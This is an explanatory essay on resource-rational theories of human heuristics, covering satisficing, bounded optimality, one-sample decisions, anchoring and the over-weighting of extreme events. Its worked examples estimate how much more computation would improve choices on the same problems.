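# Resource-rational accounts of human heuristics and what more computation would buy

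## What it means to call a heuristic resource-rational

Resource rationality is an idea in cognitive science about why people use heuristics. A heuristic is a simple procedure for judging or choosing that skips most of the available information or calculation, such as taking the first acceptable flat instead of viewing every flat in town. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that heuristics lead to predictable mistakes. Researchers who hold the resource-rational view accept this but argue that many heuristics are still close to the best a brain could do, because thinking takes time and effort that a person could use for something else.

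If resource-rational accounts of human heuristics are right, an agent that can compute far more than a person might choose much better on the same problems, or only slightly better. To determine which, we first need to define exactly what "the best a brain could do" means. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists took decades to work out that definition.

### From satisficing to bounded optimality

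Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know their options, can put a value on every outcome, and pick the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability). In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform, or could perform, these computations in choices of any complexity.

Simon described how a person might choose without looking for the best option. In his example, someone selling a house settles on an acceptable price of $15,000 and takes the first offer that reaches it. This threshold, the "aspiration level", rises when acceptable offers come easily and falls when they don't. In 1956 Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing". It can save a lot of calculation. Simon took two chess positions from the middle of a game and looked eight moves ahead for each player,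 which allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. Because he was searching for a good move rather than the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

The threshold itself has a best value, which Simon derived in an appendix. The seller's best acceptance price today equals what the house would fetch on average if the seller kept it today and set the best acceptance prices from tomorrow on. But the seller needs nearly complete knowledge of how likely every later offer is to compute this. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they saw offers.

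In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced several errors in human judgment to fast but fallible heuristics. They found that people's numerical estimates stay close to the number they started from (anchoring), that people neglect how common a condition is when they judge whether someone has it (base-rate neglect), and that people rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone (the conjunction fallacy). In *Resource-rational analysis*, the cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that psychologists have since proposed so many heuristics that it is hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. They add that psychologists have often invoked "bounded rationality" without saying which mental limits they meant or how those limits produce the errors.

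John Anderson, another psychologist, started from the opposite end in 1990. In his "rational analysis" the researcher states what a mental ability is for, models the environment to which it has adapted, derives the best behaviour for that environment, and checks the prediction against experiments. Some apparent blunders then turn out to be good responses to everyday life that misfire in the laboratory. But Anderson's recipe calls for only minimal assumptions about computational limits, and a theory with hardly any limits in it cannot explain errors that come from the limits. (A separate school took Simon's work in another direction: Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) understand rationality as a fit between mind and environment, and study the simple rules that exploit it.)

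In the 1987 artificial intelligence paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Eric Horvitz considered decision programs for medicine, where a full probabilistic analysis can take longer than the doctor has. He split the value of running such a program into the benefit to the decision and the losses from the reasoning itself, chiefly from delay. When those losses are counted, a rough method can be worth more than the complete one.

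Russell and Subramanian made this idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent would at every instant do whatever maximises expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. No real machine manages this outside trivial settings, because computing takes time. A chess program might find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Requiring the machine to think only as long as the benefit outweighs the delay doesn't help much, because working out how long to think also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore ranked whole programs instead of single choices. For a given machine and the range of situations it will meet, the best program is the one that achieves the highest average utility of all the programs the machine can run, with the effects of delays included. The utility it achieves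 is the bounded optimum. Some program must reach this optimum, whereas there is no guarantee that any program can be perfectly rational.

Their example is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the address on each letter and route the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. For a simple class of programs, they proved that if every second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure whose quality, minus the loss from its running time, is highest.

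### The best heuristic for a brain

Lieder and Griffiths put a brain in the place of the machine. Write $B$ for the brain, $H_B$ for the set of heuristics that this brain can execute, $E$ for the environment, and $s_0$ for the starting situation, meaning what the person has observed and already believes. The best heuristic is then

$$h^{\star} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{h \in H_B} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] \Big)$$

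The bounded optimum for a brain is the procedure, among those it can execute, with the highest expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of computation. A heuristic is resource-rational if it reaches, or nearly reaches, this optimum for a human brain. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs ($t_h$), which mental resources it uses or blocks meanwhile ($\rho$), and the reward those resources would have produced elsewhere ($\lambda$). It must be in the same units as the reward to be subtracted from it.

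$H_B$ contains most of the psychological assumptions. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the mind has a small set of elementary operations and that each operation takes time. For example, people can count and recall, but they cannot simply apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. There may also be other limits, such as the size of working memory.

Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the work of solving the equation, so a person facing a decision can usually use a ready-made rule instead of solving it in their head. Satisficing is one such rule. Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that, in certain problems where information is costly, a satisficer with an adjustable aspiration level achieves the bounded optimum.

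One can also look at the trade-off step by step. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of thinking. A step is not worth taking on its own account if that improvement is worth less than the time and effort the step uses. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, use the term for the net value of a whole sequence of steps. They take the value of the action that will look best once the thinking is over, average it across all the beliefs the thinking might produce, and subtract the value of the time and effort used. A step that is useless alone can still be valuable as preparation for the next one, so choosing the first step well strictly requires planning several steps ahead.

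To apply the definition to a particular ability, Lieder and Griffiths prescribe five steps:

1. State the problem that the ability solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Posit a class of procedures the mind might use to approximate that solution, what they cost, and what extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure in the class with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
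5. Where they disagree, revise the assumptions about the problem or about the mind's limits, and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Griffiths and colleagues insist that the ideal solution in step 1 should contain no mental limits. Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories includes such a limit, because it takes objects one at a time and tracks only one possible grouping. When this shortcut is part of the theory, researchers can't tell how far it falls short of the ideal.

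### Three levels of performance, two gaps

The five steps yield three levels of performance on any problem. Step 4 involves measuring what people achieve. Step 3 gives the bounded optimum, at least if the researcher has the brain's limits right. Step 1 gives the unbounded optimum, the best choice on the available information if computation were free and instant. (This is not omniscience. An unbounded reasoner who knows nothing about tomorrow's offers for the house still has to guess.)

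An invented example shows how far apart the levels can be. A buyer has to pick one of twenty second-hand laptops from a website that lists twelve features for each. A procedure's gain is how much better, in dollars, the chosen laptop is than one picked at random. The buyer's time is worth $1 a minute.

| Procedure | Minutes for a person | Expected gain | Gain minus time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0 | $0 | $0 |
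| Compare prices | 4 | $40 | $36 |
| Compare prices and battery life | 10 | $60 | $50 |
| Compare all twelve features | 50 | $80 | $30 |
| Weigh every feature against every likely use | impossible | $100 | none |

The bounded optimum is $50, which the buyer gets by comparing only price and battery life. Comparing the other ten features as well has a value of computation of $20 but costs $40, so it isn't worth doing. The unbounded optimum is $100. If the actual buyer compares the right two features but then dithers for three minutes, they end up with $47.

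The buyer is $3 short of the bounded optimum, which is the best result a brain can achieve, and the bounded optimum is $50 short of the unbounded one. When researchers call a human heuristic near-optimal, they are referring to the $3 gap. More computation could improve the result further by closing some of the $50 gap. The headroom is the total difference between what people achieve and the unbounded optimum on the same problem, here $53. This buyer gets 94% of the bounded optimum but less than half of the unbounded one.

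Suppose instead that the features beyond the first two hardly matter, so that comparing all twelve gains $61 and the full calculation gains $62. The buyer still ends up with $47 and the bounded optimum is still $50, so the buyer's near-perfect score against that optimum doesn't change. But the second gap shrinks from $50 to $12. Of that $12, $10 is the price of the ten minutes and only $2 comes from picking a better laptop, compared with $40 in the original version.

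In 1955, Simon warned that people's approximations might not be the best even at the level of complexity people can handle. He also distinguished the question of how to act rationally within one's limits from that of how to raise those limits.

The size of the first gap in real people is still unknown. Lieder and Griffiths wrote in 2020 that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". They do not expect people to be perfectly resource-rational, since the learning and evolution that shape heuristics are themselves limited. The brain's true limits are also hard to measure independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Lieder and Griffiths offer the framework mainly as a method for working out how the mind operates, but they also use it to reassess how rational people are. Colombo (2020) points out this double role in *Resource-rationality as a normative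 standard of human rationality*, a commentary on their article. Reassessing people's rationality depends much more heavily on getting the brain's limits right.

### Cheaper steps and new procedures

An agent can have more computation than a person either because each step of its thinking takes fewer resources or because it can carry out procedures that a person cannot. These two advantages correspond to the two limits that Lieder and Griffiths build into $H_B$.

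The first case is one in which each step of thinking takes less time. If the laptop buyer's brain ran twice as fast, comparing two features would take five minutes and net $55, while comparing all twelve would take 25 minutes and also net $55. Below that speed, the two-feature rule is still best, and extra speed only saves time. Above it, comparing all twelve features nets more. At ten times human speed, the full comparison nets $75 and the two-feature rule nets $59, so the heuristic that was right for the slower brain is now a mistake. Further speed adds little, since the full comparison nets $79.50 at a hundred times human speed and can never net more than $80.

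Deadlines make the gains from faster computation more uneven. The computing budget, the amount of computation an agent can do on a problem before it must act, is then fixed. Russell and Subramanian proved, again for their simple class of programs, that the best program is the highest-quality one that finishes in time. Suppose the website closes in 15 minutes and the buyer loses nothing by using the time before then. The ordinary buyer can finish the two-feature comparison and gains $60. Doubling the buyer's speed doesn't increase the gain, because comparing all twelve features would still take 25 minutes. At four times the original speed, the full comparison takes 12.5 minutes and the gain rises to $80.

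The buyer can't get the last $20 just by thinking faster, because it requires the calculation in the bottom row of the table, and no person can hold twelve features, twenty laptops and dozens of possible uses in mind together. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the set of programs the machine can run has to change, for instance because it has more memory. Lieder and Griffiths give a similar example in people, where a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items at once might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. If a machine with enough memory can do the full laptop calculation in two minutes, and its time also costs $1 a minute, the bounded optimum for that machine is $98.

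## Choosing between two options after imagining one or a few outcomes

A driver has to get to the airport by a bridge or a tunnel and doesn't know which has less traffic. The driver could picture how the traffic might look today and take the route that is faster in that picture. The picture is a sample, meaning one imagined or remembered outcome that the mind draws at random, with more likely outcomes drawn more often. With unlimited time, the driver could picture thousands of possible days and count how often each route was faster.

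In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) use this example to show that a person should often take just one sample before choosing. We can also use their model to calculate how much better an agent would choose if it could take millions of samples.

### Why psychologists think people use so few samples

The idea came from a puzzle about averages. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film that has earned $10 million so far will earn in total, or how long an 18-year-old man will live. Each student made one prediction for each of five quantities.

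Bayes' theorem gives the ideal answer to such questions. It combines how common each possible total is in the world with how likely one would be to see the partial figure if that total were correct. Most films earn little and a few earn fortunes, so the best guess is about 50% more than a film has earned so far, or $60 million for a film that has earned $40 million. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess is about 75 for an 18-year-old and only slightly more than 96 for a 96-year-old. The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for life spans, film lengths, film earnings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives.

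However, individual answers varied a lot. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, argued that the medians hide how little each person knows. At a livestock show in 1906, visitors' guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound off the true weight, but this doesn't show that each visitor was an expert. Mozer and colleagues simulated people who each remember only two examples. Asked about a cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes, a simulated person recalls two baking times, drops any shorter than 35 minutes, and gives the smaller of those that remain. If none remain, the person adds 30% to the 35 minutes. Crowds of these simulated people matched the students' medians better than the Bayesian model did for six of the eight quantities. Mozer and colleagues wrote that they would have counted the simulation as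 a version of the Bayesian account if it had needed 20 examples per person, but they considered it a different theory because it needed only two.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested whether people rely on the same few memories every time. They had 35 people make 20 predictions about each quantity, and a computer picked the number in each new question at random between zero and the person's previous answer. Someone with two fixed memories would soon settle on the smaller one and keep repeating it. People didn't do this. For film earnings, 34 of the 35 were still giving higher answers to higher numbers in the last ten questions, and the spread of answers resembled the spread of real film earnings. So people know more than two examples. But Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that the results also fit a person who has many memories and draws a small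 new sample of them for each question.

Research on category learning offers similar evidence. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, modelled how people sort new objects into two categories after studying examples of each. The share of people who put an object in the first category almost exactly matched a Bayesian calculation that weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person's answers across seven test objects looked as if that person had picked one or a few rules and stuck to them, with more people picking the more probable rules.

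Vul and colleagues accept that people use very few samples but deny that this makes people non-Bayesian. Statisticians also use samples when an exact Bayesian calculation is too large, although they usually take hundreds or thousands. Whether a calculation with one sample counts as "Bayesian" is partly a question of labels, but one can calculate how much worse using one sample makes a person's choices.

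### How often a few samples pick the right option

In the model, exactly one of two options is right. Given everything the person knows, the more promising option is right with probability $p$. An ideal reasoner always picks that option, and so is right with probability $p$. The sampler draws $k$ samples, each of which favours the more promising option with probability $p$, and picks the option that most of them favour.

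Suppose $p$ is 70%. With one sample, the sampler picks the more promising option 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, so it is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Three samples raise this to 61% and eleven to 67%. The ideal reasoner is right in 70% of cases.

People don't know $p$ in advance, so Vul and colleagues average over all its values from 50% to 100%, treating each as equally likely. They present the results as curves, but for odd $k$ their assumptions also lead to an exact formula. (Even numbers can be ignored, because adding one more sample to an odd number can at most produce a tie.)

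The derivation is short. If nothing is known about the options beforehand, then every possible split of the $k$ samples between them is equally likely. And if $m$ of the $k$ samples favour an option, the probability that this option is right is $(m+1)/(k+2)$. With three samples, for example, the majority is equally likely to be three or two. A majority of three is right 4/5 of the time and a majority of two is right 3/5 of the time, which averages 70%. For any odd $k$, the average majority is $(3k+1)/4$, so

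$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{\frac{3k+1}{4}+1}{k+2} = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

| Samples | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (random guess) | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| 11 | 73.1% |
| 101 | 74.8% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample provides two thirds of the maximum gain that sampling can give over random guessing. This agrees with the curves of Vul and colleagues, who conclude that the first sample brings the vast majority of the gain.

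Accuracy can't rise above 75% however many samples a person takes, because the outcomes themselves are uncertain. If the tunnel is faster on 70% of days like this one, a driver who knows this exactly and takes the tunnel will still be wrong on the other 30%. More thought can't reduce that figure, although a traffic report could. In the terms used earlier, 75% is the unbounded optimum, and someone who decides on one sample has a headroom of 8.3 percentage points.

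The 8.3-point gain depends on all values of $p$ being equally likely. If the options are nearly equal, there is almost nothing to gain from finding the better one, and if one is almost certainly right, the first sample will nearly always reveal it. The gain from unlimited samples is largest when $p$ is 75%, where one sample is right 62.5% of the time and unlimited sampling is right 75% of the time. So whatever mixture of problems a person faces, unlimited sampling can't beat a single sample by more than 12.5 points on average in this kind of choice.

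### When another sample is worth the wait

So far samples have been free. Vul and colleagues give them a cost in time, because a person who spends less time on each choice can make more choices. Let $R$ be the time it takes to act divided by the time it takes to draw one sample. Each choice then takes $R + k$ units of time, where one unit is the time for one sample. If a right choice gains one point and a wrong choice loses one, the average reward is

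$$\text{points per unit of time} = \frac{k+1}{2(k+2)(R+k)}$$

Comparing this expression for $k$ and $k+2$ shows that taking two more samples is worthwhile only when $R$ is greater than $(k+2)^2$. One sample is therefore best up to an $R$ of 9, three up to 25, and five up to 49. In general, the best number is the largest odd number that doesn't exceed the square root of $R$, so sampling 100 times faster justifies only about ten times as many samples. Vul and colleagues likewise find that one sample is best for ratios below 10.

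If wrong choices carry no penalty, even fewer samples are worthwhile. Suppose sampling once and acting each take one second. In 100 seconds, a person can make 100 random guesses and expect 50 to be right. Taking one sample before each choice leaves time for only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't improve the total. By the formula, guessing at random is best until $R$ reaches 3 (Vul and colleagues put this threshold at 2), and taking one sample is then best until $R$ reaches 39.

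Vul and colleagues think an $R$ of about 10 is reasonable for laboratory experiments, where a trial takes a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds, though they admit this is speculation. If thinking takes effort as well as time, the best number of samples is even lower. They also tried procedures that stop as soon as enough samples agree, and these used about the same number of samples on average.

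People seem to take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 experiments in which people repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, the best policy is to bet on it every time, but many people bet on it about 70% of the time, as they would if they based each bet on one sample. The more money people stood to gain from the better policy, the closer they came to it (the correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61). People should take more samples when the stakes are higher, but this result doesn't show that they take the best number.

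### The same choice at a million times the speed

If a person needs 0.2 seconds for a sample and 1.8 seconds to act, $R$ is 9. With one sample per choice, this person makes 1,800 choices an hour, 1,200 right and 600 wrong, for a net score of 600.

An agent that draws samples a million times faster but acts at the same speed has an $R$ of 9 million, and its best number of samples is 2,999. Its accuracy is 74.99%, about 8 percentage points higher than the person's. It also saves nearly all of the 0.2 seconds the person spends sampling, so it makes almost 2,000 choices an hour and scores about 999 points. About 300 of the extra 400 points come from choosing better and the other 100 from choosing sooner. Speeding up its sampling by another factor of a million would add less than one point an hour.

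The result is very different if the agent can also act a million times faster, as a program that trades or sorts messages might. $R$ is then back to 9, and one sample is again as good as any other number. The agent is right only two thirds of the time, like the person, but it makes a million times as many choices and earns a million times as much. This holds only if that many choices are available, as they are in some jobs but not when driving to the airport.

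Both calculations assume that a person's samples come from the right beliefs, which is sometimes false. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students how long a pharaoh would reign in total, their answers were too high, and a separate group put a typical reign at 30 years, nearly twice the real figure. Someone with this belief could imagine a million reigns and still answer too high, so learning the real figure would help more than extra computation. In other cases a person has all the relevant facts but hasn't worked out what they imply, and more computation could improve the beliefs themselves. Vul and colleagues note that producing even one proper sample from a complicated model of the world may take a lot of computation. An agent whose samples were poor could therefore gain more than 8 points.

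The model also treats every mistake as equally costly, which leaves out rare disasters that a few samples will usually miss.

### More options, and answers on a scale

Choosing from a single sample is less accurate when there are more options. Vul and colleagues simulated choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, only one of them right, again treating every way of dividing the probability among the options as equally likely. Under that assumption, a choice based on one sample is right with probability $2/(N+1)$ for $N$ options, and an ideal reasoner's choice is right with probability $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N})/N$.

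| Options | Random guess | One sample | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 52.1% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 12.7% |

With two options, unlimited samples make a person right about an eighth more often than one sample does. With 32 options they more than double the success rate, although the ideal reasoner still fails seven times out of eight. (The assumption matters a lot in this case, because it spreads the probability thinly. If one of the 32 options usually stands out, one sample does much better.)

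Vul and colleagues find that even with 32 options, one sample remains the best number over a wide range of sampling times. With that many options, one sample does not bring choices close to the ideal, but further samples take too long to be worthwhile. As the time per sample falls, the best number rises faster than it does with two options, reaching 75 within the range they tested. When the time per sample is fixed, the best number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, as do people's response times, a pattern psychologists call the Hick–Hyman law.

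Many decisions have a scale of answers instead of a list, such as how long to wait for a late friend. For these, Vul and colleagues assume that the reward is highest for the exact answer and falls off along a bell curve on either side. The sampler answers with the average of its samples. If $r$ is the spread of the person's uncertainty divided by the width of the reward curve, the expected share of the full reward is

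$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(1 + 1/k)}}$$

When the target is easy ($r$ is small), one sample does nearly as well as unlimited samples. Unlimited samples help most in absolute terms when $r$ is about 1.2, where they raise the share from 51% to 64%. This gain of 13 percentage points is similar to the largest possible gain with two options.

Vul and colleagues report that the best number of samples reaches 70 at intermediate difficulty, and that one sample is best for both very easy targets and nearly hopeless ones, like dropping a paper ball from the Empire State Building into a bin on the ground. But their assumptions seem to imply that taking more than one sample is better for the nearly hopeless targets. When $r$ is 10, unlimited samples raise the share only from 7% to 10%, but that is about 40% more reward. An agent that wants the most reward per hour should care about this proportional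 gain. If $R$ is 1,000, it would earn about a third more by taking 22 samples than by taking one.

Having few samples reduces accuracy much more when people must estimate a probability than when they must choose between two options. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that one would need more than 25,000 observations to be practically certain of the true probability of an event with two outcomes. A person who imagines a single outcome and reports how often the event occurred can only say 0% or 100%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people correct for this by moving their estimates away from the extremes. In their model, this correction makes the estimates more accurate but also leads to inconsistencies such as the conjunction fallacy.

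If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, an estimate based on one sample is typically off by 24 percentage points, even with the best possible correction. With 100 samples the error is 4 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.4. This extra precision hardly helps a driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel, but it does help an insurer setting a premium or a forecaster scored on the stated probability.

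## Estimates that stay near a first guess, and rare disasters that loom too large

In the choice between the bridge and the tunnel, the driver's samples were fair, meaning that each kind of day came to mind as often as it really occurs. People's actual samples may not be fair, which could explain two well-known biases. One is anchoring, which keeps people's estimates too close to the number they started from. The other is overestimating how often rare and extreme events, such as murders, happen. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and several co-authors argue that both biases are part of the best procedure a brain can follow when it can do only a little computation. If so, an agent that can do much more computation needs neither bias, although dropping them doesn't always improve its choices by much.

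### When to stop adjusting a first guess

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked for an exact estimate. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number was random. People often supply the starting number themselves. For example, Americans guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust downwards.

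*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) models adjustment as a series of small random steps. At each step the mind considers a number close to its current estimate. It always switches to a more plausible number, and it switches to a less plausible one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities, so it accepts a number half as plausible as the current one half the time. After enough steps the estimate is a fair sample from the person's beliefs, wherever it started. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, when a distribution is too complicated to sample directly.

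After only a few steps, the estimate still leans towards the starting number. Let $a$ be that number, $x$ the value that the person's knowledge points to, and $r$ the share of the distance that remains after each step. After $t$ steps,

$$\text{average estimate} \approx r^{t}a + (1-r^{t})\,x$$

Each step shrinks the error by a constant factor and takes the same amount of time. The person should stop when the next step would reduce the error too little to justify the time it takes.

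Suppose a first guess is 100 units off, each step removes 20% of the remaining error, and a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least one unit of error. The first step removes 20 units, the fourteenth removes 1.1, and the fifteenth would remove only 0.9. It is therefore best to stop after 14 steps, with 4.4 units of error left.

If the penalty for each step is a thousandth as large, 45 steps are worthwhile and the remaining error is 0.004 units. The bias almost disappears, but the estimate improves by only 4.4 units on a problem that began with an error of 100. The total penalty for error and thinking falls from 18.4 units to 0.05, mostly because the penalty for thinking is so much smaller.

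The improvement is much larger if each step removes less of the error:

| Error removed per step | Best number of steps | Error left | Best number at a thousandth of the cost | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 4.4 | 45 | 0.004 |
| 5% | 32 | 19.4 | 167 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 688 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row, the improvement from the first step would exactly offset the effort it takes, so a person does just as well to report the first guess unchanged. An agent whose steps take little effort removes almost all of the error. A person can therefore be perfectly resource-rational and still be far from the truth if each step of thinking reduces the error only slightly. A different procedure eliminates some errors of this kind. For example, people who estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8 sometimes start from 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, but a pocket calculator finds the full product, 40,320, in seven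 multiplications.

In these examples the person knows how large the error is. Lieder assumes that real people don't, and that they choose in advance the number of steps that works best on average. This explains why the bias tends to grow with how far the starting number is from the truth. After 14 steps that each remove 20% of the remaining error, a guess that began 1,000 units off is still 44 units off.

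The error also does not fall to zero in the full model, because a person who has adjusted long enough still has only one sample. If the person's beliefs form a bell curve and are well founded, averaging many such samples reduces the typical error by another 29%, and only better information can reduce it more. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, had already found that decisions can be reasonably accurate long before the sampling process has settled.

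### Predicting buses when time or errors cost points

If people weigh time against error, they should adjust a first guess less when slowness is penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this in two online experiments. Participants saw a bus timetable, studied ten past departure times, and learned when a passenger had reached the stop. They then clicked on a timeline to predict when the passenger would get on a bus. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither.

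In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, participants chose their own starting point. Lieder and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that it was about 7.5 minutes after the scheduled departure. In the second, with 43 people, participants first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the inferred starting point towards the actual departure time.

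| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own starting point | After a stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, the penalties for time and for error each changed people's adjustments in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that people respond to the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but weaker evidence that they balance the two in the best way. When errors carried no penalty and each second lost 30 points, the highest-scoring response was to click anywhere at once, yet people still covered about a fifth of the distance. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each penalty, the experiments can't show whether people tune their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

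The stated times also affected predictions less than the simple model implies. They were three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus, and buses on the example route ran 20 minutes apart. If people had started from the stated time and covered only 30% of the distance, their average predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by two. Most people probably didn't start from the stated time. People may also treat a number in a question as a hint about the answer, which is sensible in ordinary conversation, and more computation wouldn't remove that part of the effect.

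The experimenters' program drew each actual departure time at random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would cover less than 100% of the distance. The 40% or more of the distance that participants left uncovered in the table therefore overstates how much they could have improved. The experiments show how people respond to costs, but they don't measure how much better people's predictions could have been.

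### Why a small sample should favour extreme outcomes

So far, small errors have done little harm. But in some decisions, one possible outcome is so bad that overlooking it once outweighs everything else.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu use the example of Russian roulette in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. A revolver has six chambers and one bullet. Surviving a turn has a utility of 1, for the thrill, and dying has a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagines a few outcomes, sampled at their true probabilities, and averages their utilities will refuse to play only if at least one sample is the bullet. The probability that the bullet never appears in $n$ samples is $(5/6)^n$, which is still 16% after ten. A 99.9% chance of sampling the bullet at least once requires 38 samples, and a 99.99% chance requires 51.

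In ordinary choices between two options, taking one sample is often best. In roulette, the best number is about 95 if each sample reduces utility by as much as the thrill adds.

Rarer disasters are much harder to notice. Suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units and otherwise gains at most one unit. The ride loses about 1,000 units on average. But a person needs almost 700,000 fair samples to have even a 50% chance of thinking of the crash.

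Lieder and colleagues propose that the mind avoids this problem by sampling unfairly. In their procedure, utility-weighted sampling, the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by the size of its stake:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\lvert \Delta u(o) \rvert$$

Here $p(o)$ is the real probability of the outcome $o$, and $\Delta u(o)$ is how much better or worse that outcome is than the result of not acting. In roulette, death has a weight of about 167 million and survival less than one, so the first sample is almost certain to be death. In the motorcycle example, a single sample is the crash about 99.9% of the time.

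The advantage comes from a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is how far an estimate is off on average, and variance is how much it changes from one set of samples to the next. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Estimates from fair samples have no bias, but their variance can be enormous. With five fair samples of roulette, a person judges the game to be worth +1 about 40% of the time, and otherwise judges it to be a loss of at least 200 million. If the mind instead draws outcomes in proportion to how much they matter, different sets of samples are much more alike.

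The procedure compensates for drawing extreme outcomes so often by giving each of them less weight in the average. With few samples, this correction leaves some bias. After one draw in Russian roulette, the estimated loss is nearly always a billion, six times the true average of 167 million. The person greatly overestimates the danger but still makes the right decision.

The same procedure works for large gains. Lieder and colleagues compare a sure $1 with a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The ticket turns out either $98 better than the sure $1 or $2 worse. Multiplying these differences by their probabilities gives 9.8 and 1.8, so the win should come to mind in about 84% of draws. A person who picks the option that does better in most of the imagined cases would therefore choose the ticket about 84% of the time after a single draw. This is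 the better choice, because the ticket is worth $8 more on average. Someone who sampled outcomes at their actual probabilities would need 18 draws to do as well.

The mind could sample this way without multiplying anything. Lieder and colleagues suppose that each experience leaves a memory trace, and that extreme experiences leave stronger ones. Frequent events then come to mind because they have left many traces, and extreme events because their traces are strong.

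### Do people overestimate what is extreme?

To test the idea, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. On average, estimates for murder were about 160 times the true figure, those for fatal accidents about 36 times, and those for suicide about ten times. Estimates of how many adults had moved home were about half the true figure.

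The pattern has exceptions. People rated serious injury or illness among the five most extreme events but, if anything, underestimated its frequency. Across individual judgements, the correlation was only 0.14.

Murder and suicide are also rare, and guesses about very small numbers may be too high whether or not the event is extreme. Lieder and colleagues also cite experiments by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, which are more convincing. In these experiments, people remembered extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often. The stronger this memory bias was, the more the extreme outcomes influenced people's choices.

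### Replacing the bias with computation

The motorcycle example shows how valuable extra computation can be when one error is ruinous. Someone who takes 100 fair samples almost never thinks of the crash, so they ride without a helmet and lose about 1,000 units on average. Without exaggerating the danger, an agent that takes ten million fair samples overlooks the crash less than once in 20,000 decisions, which reduces the average loss to about 0.05 units.

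But a person who takes one utility-weighted sample overlooks the crash only once in 1,000 decisions, losing about one unit on average. An agent with ten million samples gains almost nothing over this person, because the bias already provides most of the benefit of the extra computation.

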